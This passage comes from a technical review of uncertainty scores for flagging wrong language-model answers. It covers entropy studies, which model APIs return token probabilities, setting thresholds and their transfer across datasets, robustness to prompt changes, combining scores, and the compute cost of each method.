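The total fall in entropy from first step to last did not predict correctness in the 300-problem test (a correlation of −0.06). Zhao describes this as shape mattering more than size, but there may be a simpler explanation. If all five answers agree from the start, as they often would on easy problems, the entropy is zero throughout, so the solution counts as having no rise but its total fall is also zero. Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the absence of a rise still predicted correctness after Zhao adjusted for question length, solution length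 and agreement between three full solutions.

The entropy method uses about 1,500 tokens per problem. Ordinary sampling of three complete solutions took 831 tokens and was at least as accurate. When both methods kept the same share of problems, accuracy was 70.6% for those chosen by how well the three solutions agreed and 68.8% for those chosen by entropy.

Other studies find that the size of the fall does matter. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and more frequent drops in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. *InfoDensity* (2026) finds the same general pattern in five models on four datasets, with entropy falling further and ending lower in correct solutions. The decline was weaker for two Qwen3 base models on two of the datasets.

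These results don't contradict Zhao's, because they concern the entropy of the next token. That entropy can be high when the answer is settled, for example when the model could equally well write "wait" or "therefore" after reaching 42, and low when the answer is still open, as in the middle of copying out a long number. When it falls sharply, the text has become more predictable, whereas a large fall in Zhao's entropy means that the model started with several possible answers and ended with one. This can happen just as easily when the final answer is wrong.

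Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, measured uncertainty about both the next token and the model's eventual answer in the same texts. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each measure of uncertainty, they recorded its average early, midway and late in the reasoning, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. On GSM8K, a simple classifier trained on these features predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807. Most of its predictive power came from uncertainty about the next token, which was usually higher in incorrect reasoning and fell less.

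On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, results ranged from 0.519 to 0.799, and two of the five models were close to chance. The profile therefore can't yet serve as a general error detector. It also needs labelled answers for each model and task, and some of its features require white-box access, although next-token entropy alone did nearly as well on the best combination.

Grünefeld and colleagues also reached an AUROC of 0.801 from the first 300 tokens and suggest that a system could stop bad reasoning early. But for models that don't reason at length, 300 tokens may often be the whole solution, since Zhao's solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 235 tokens.

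Training can also change the signal. The method in *ERR+* gives models a bonus for drops in next-token entropy, but only when the final answer is correct. A model that has learned to produce these drops may also produce them when it is wrong, which would make falling entropy weaker evidence that its answer is right.

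## What does it take to use these scores in a working system?

To use a token score, a developer first needs a model that returns token probabilities. Several of the strongest commercial models no longer return them, and the rules change often, so the statements below include dates.

### Which services return token probabilities?

According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its interfaces, developers can request between 0 and 20 candidate tokens at each position. But the setting doesn't work with every model. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* lists it among the settings to remove whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no option to turn reasoning off, so they can't return token probabilities.

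Google made a similar change. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI service, with up to 20 alternatives per position. In 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models didn't return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quote an error message consistent with it.

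| Model | Token probabilities | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off, up to 20 candidates | November 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 candidates, until OpenAI shuts the models down on 14 January 2027 | November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 candidates | July 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, according to the forum reply | 2026 |

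The second row is partly an inference. OpenAI's guide rules out the setting when reasoning is on, which implies that it works when reasoning is off, but it may not always work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the chosen token's probability, but three failed when asked for two or more candidates. Access to Gemini 2.5 Flash's probabilities has also been unreliable. A developer in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* got them one day and an error the next from the same code, although J_Kvt found the feature working. Sending a test request before relying on these probabilities, and having a fallback, is the safest approach.

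OpenAI also returns −9999 instead of the chosen token's log-probability when that token is not among the 20 most probable. One such token in a 100-token answer raises the average negative log-probability to at least 99.99, so the other tokens would have little effect on the score. A better substitute is a bound calculated from the top 20 probabilities. If they sum to 0.98, the chosen token has a probability of at most 0.02, so its negative log-probability is at least 3.9. The problem doesn't arise with greedy decoding.

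### What is possible with less access?

Turning reasoning off to get probabilities can make both the token scores and the answers worse. The Qwen3 models described earlier had better token scores with reasoning on.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid most of these restrictions. Someone who runs the model can read every logit, though the serving software may return less by default. For example, a reply in *Add scores output from TGI* explains that Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference returns the log-probabilities of the output tokens and a few top alternatives, but not normally the full set of logits.

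A few top log-probabilities often suffice. Moslonka and colleagues (January 2026) designed the entropy production rate for services that return only these. It is essentially the mean token entropy of a single answer, computed from the returned candidates, so it shares the truncation problem described earlier.

If a service returns only text, SelfCheckGPT and the version of semantic entropy that counts samples still work. However, OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so they can't raise the temperature if the samples are too similar, or match the temperatures used in most published tests. Other options are to use an open model's probabilities instead, which worked poorly on GPT-3's text, or to have a second model check the answer.

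### How does a score become a decision?

A score is useful only if the system treats high-scoring answers differently. The developer collects answers from the system, labels them as right or wrong, and chooses a threshold for flagging answers. Suppose 50 of 200 labelled answers are wrong, and the developer wants to catch 80% of the errors. The threshold then has to be low enough to flag 40 of the wrong answers. If it also flags 30 of the 150 right ones, the system flags 70 answers and lets 130 through. Of those 130, 10 are wrong, so the error rate among the answers users see falls from 25% to 7.7%.

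The value of a flag depends on how common errors are. In this example, 57% of flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of answers were wrong in everyday use and the score separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, the same threshold would flag 230 of every 1,000 answers, and 40 of those (17%) would be wrong. Reviewers who mostly see correct answers may start to ignore the flags.

If the scores are calibrated, the costs can determine the threshold. Suppose a review costs $2, always finds the error, and prevents a loss of $20 when the answer is wrong. Review is then worthwhile when

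$$P(\text{wrong}) \times 20 > 2$$

that is, when the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Raw token probabilities rarely support this calculation, because they are often poorly calibrated after fine-tuning.

The system can do several things with a flagged answer:

- **Abstain.** This is cheap, but users lose the correct answers that the score flags by mistake.
- **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches for documents and answers again. This suits gaps in knowledge, but if the question is ambiguous, it is better to ask the user what they meant.
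- **Send the answer to a person.** This makes sense when errors are expensive and there are few enough flags for someone to read.

Dong describes two rules for classification tasks. One accepts a label only if its probability is above a set level, such as 90%. The other sends the case to a person if the two most probable labels have similar log-probabilities. In Dong's example, a model labels a restaurant review "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or 97.9%. The next label's log-probability is 4.8 lower, so "Neutral" would be accepted under both rules. Token scores suit classification because the possible answers are fixed and short, which avoids most of the problems caused by differences in wording and length.

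Dong also suggests using the average log-probability of an answer to judge how well retrieved documents support it. In a demonstration with three scenarios, the answer based on good documents had the highest average. This is weak evidence that the check works in general, since average log-probability did worse than chance on document-based answers in the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues.

### Does a threshold work on new questions?

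A threshold chosen on one set of questions may catch far more or far fewer errors on another. Bakman and colleagues measured this for 19 methods using average recall error (ARE). For each target recall $r^*$ (the share of wrong answers to flag), they chose a threshold on 500 labelled answers, applied it to 1,000 test answers, and recorded the recall $r$ that it actually achieved. The ARE is the average gap:

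$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r^* \in R} |r^* - r|$$

where $R$ contains every target from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. An ARE of 0.10 means that the achieved recall was 10 percentage points from the target on average. If the target was 80%, the system might catch 70% of the errors or 90%.

The table shows the ARE on TriviaQA for some of the methods, with thresholds set on three datasets. Eccentricity measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning.

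| Method | TriviaQA threshold: Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA threshold: GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions threshold: Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions threshold: GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K threshold: Llama 3 8B | GSM8K threshold: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised score | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.045 |
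| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.289 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.087 | 0.163 | 0.255 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.084 | 0.182 | 0.131 | 0.280 | 0.142 |

For Llama, MARS thresholds transferred better than those of the length-normalised score. With a threshold from Natural Questions, the ARE was 0.025 for MARS and 0.093 for the length-normalised score. With a threshold from maths problems (GSM8K), the gap was smaller, at 0.077 against 0.103. But for GPT-4o-mini, the length-normalised score did better than MARS with a threshold from Natural Questions.

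MARS, semantic entropy, eccentricity and a variant of eccentricity that scores individual answers all kept their ARE below 0.10 in every setting. Bakman and colleagues leave out the variant when they write that only the first three had consistently low errors and that every other method exceeded 0.10 at least once. The length-normalised score exceeded it by only 0.003. LARS had much larger errors, with an ARE of up to 0.289 on TriviaQA and 0.395 in the reverse test, where GPT-4o-mini answered maths problems with a threshold from TriviaQA. The training data for LARS included questions from all three datasets, so even a score trained on a kind of question can need a separate threshold for it.

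Some error remains even when the threshold comes from the same dataset. If 35% of the answers were wrong, chance alone would produce an ARE of about 0.03 with these sample sizes, which is close to what most methods got for Llama. Differences of 0.01 in the table therefore mean little. How precisely a threshold can be set depends on the number of wrong answers in the labelled set, since only those determine recall. For a target recall of 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 50 wrong answers and about 3 with 200. An accurate model makes few errors, so its developer may have to label many answers to find enough wrong ones.

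A score with a low ARE can also be bad at finding errors. Suppose the score is a random number between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.2 flags about 80% of all answers, and so about 80% of the wrong ones, on any dataset. The score's ARE would be close to zero even though it can't tell wrong answers from right ones. A developer should therefore check ARE together with AUROC or PRR.

### What happens when the prompt changes?

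Real prompts are messier than benchmark questions. Bakman and colleagues tested three kinds of change on TriviaQA and GSM8K, and measured how PRR responded.

Putting three earlier questions and answers before the current one, as in a chat, did little or no harm to most methods, except for a score based on attention weights. When the earlier questions were also maths problems, the probability-based scores for GPT-4o-mini improved on GSM8K. Typing errors in one or two characters of the question also made little difference.

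Instructions that urged the model to be confident did more harm, lowering the PRR of many methods, especially the probability-based ones for GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare several samples were less affected, perhaps because an instruction about tone changes how firmly the model states an answer more than which answer it gives.

An attacker could add such an instruction, but a developer might also do it by accident when asking for a confident style. PRR measures only ranking, so these tests don't show whether a threshold still works after the prompt changes. An instruction that raised every probability by a similar amount could leave the ranking intact but move most wrong answers below the threshold. It is safer to choose the threshold using the full prompt the system will use, and to check it again after any edit.

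### Is it worth combining several scores?

Different methods make different mistakes, so a combination may do better than any one of them. The scores are on different scales, and in a plain average, the one with the widest range would dominate. Bakman and colleagues therefore used 100 answers to normalise each score:

$$s' = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the score's mean and standard deviation on those answers. They also tried mapping each score to an estimated probability of being correct, which requires labels, and then fitting a linear model that learns how much weight to give each method. The table shows PRR for combinations of all the available methods:

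| Method | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model on calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Simple averaging clearly helped in only one of the four cases, although Bakman and colleagues describe it as very effective. On the maths problems it did worse than the best single method, probably because it gives weak scores the same weight as strong ones. The linear model was at least as good as the best single method in every case. Comparing the combinations with the best single method is somewhat harsh on them, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which method that would be.

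Averaging without the two methods that need training on labelled answers raised PRR on TriviaQA from 0.68 to 0.74 for Llama and from 0.74 to 0.82 for GPT-4o-mini, but again did slightly worse on maths. Running so many methods for every answer also takes a lot of compute. The experiment didn't test small combinations, such as one token score and one consistency score, which would be more practical.

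### How much does each method cost?

The cost usually depends mainly on how many answers the model has to generate. OpenAI's newer models don't accept the setting that used to request several answers at once, so each sample needs its own request. Reasoning makes each sample more expensive. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, an example response uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are hidden reasoning that the customer pays for but can't see. Ten more samples of that size would add 11,860 output tokens, and the consistency check could use only the 1,620 visible ones.

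A system can save money by sampling more answers only when an uncertainty score computed from the first answer is above a low threshold. If that happens for 20% of questions and each of those needs ten more samples, the system generates an average of three answers per question instead of eleven. However, it misses wrong answers that score below the threshold, because it doesn't sample those questions again.

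The table gives typical requirements from the studies in earlier sections and from Bakman and colleagues, who used five samples for most sampling methods. Every method also needs some labelled answers to set a threshold.

| Method | Answers generated | Extra models | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed or average log-probability | 1 | None | Grey-box |
| Mean token entropy | 1 | None | Grey-box, with several candidates per position |
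| MARS | 1 | Importance network (110 million parameters) | Grey-box |
| CCP | 1 | NLI model, and a language model to extract claims from long texts | Grey-box, with several candidates per position |
| LARS | 1 | Network of about 125 million parameters, trained on labelled answers | Grey-box |
| Classifier on internal states | 1 | Small classifier, trained on labelled answers | White-box |
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a short follow-up question | None | Black-box |
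| P(True) | 1, plus a short follow-up question; some versions add 5 samples | None | Usually grey-box |
| Sequence entropy | 5–10 | None | Grey-box |
| Semantic entropy | 5–10, plus the answer itself | NLI model | Grey-box, or black-box if it counts samples |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 1, plus 5–20 samples | NLI model | Black-box |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 1, plus 4–20 samples | Language model, called once for each sentence and sample | Black-box |
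| SAC3, rephrased questions | 1, plus 2–5 rephrased questions | Language model to write and compare them | Black-box |
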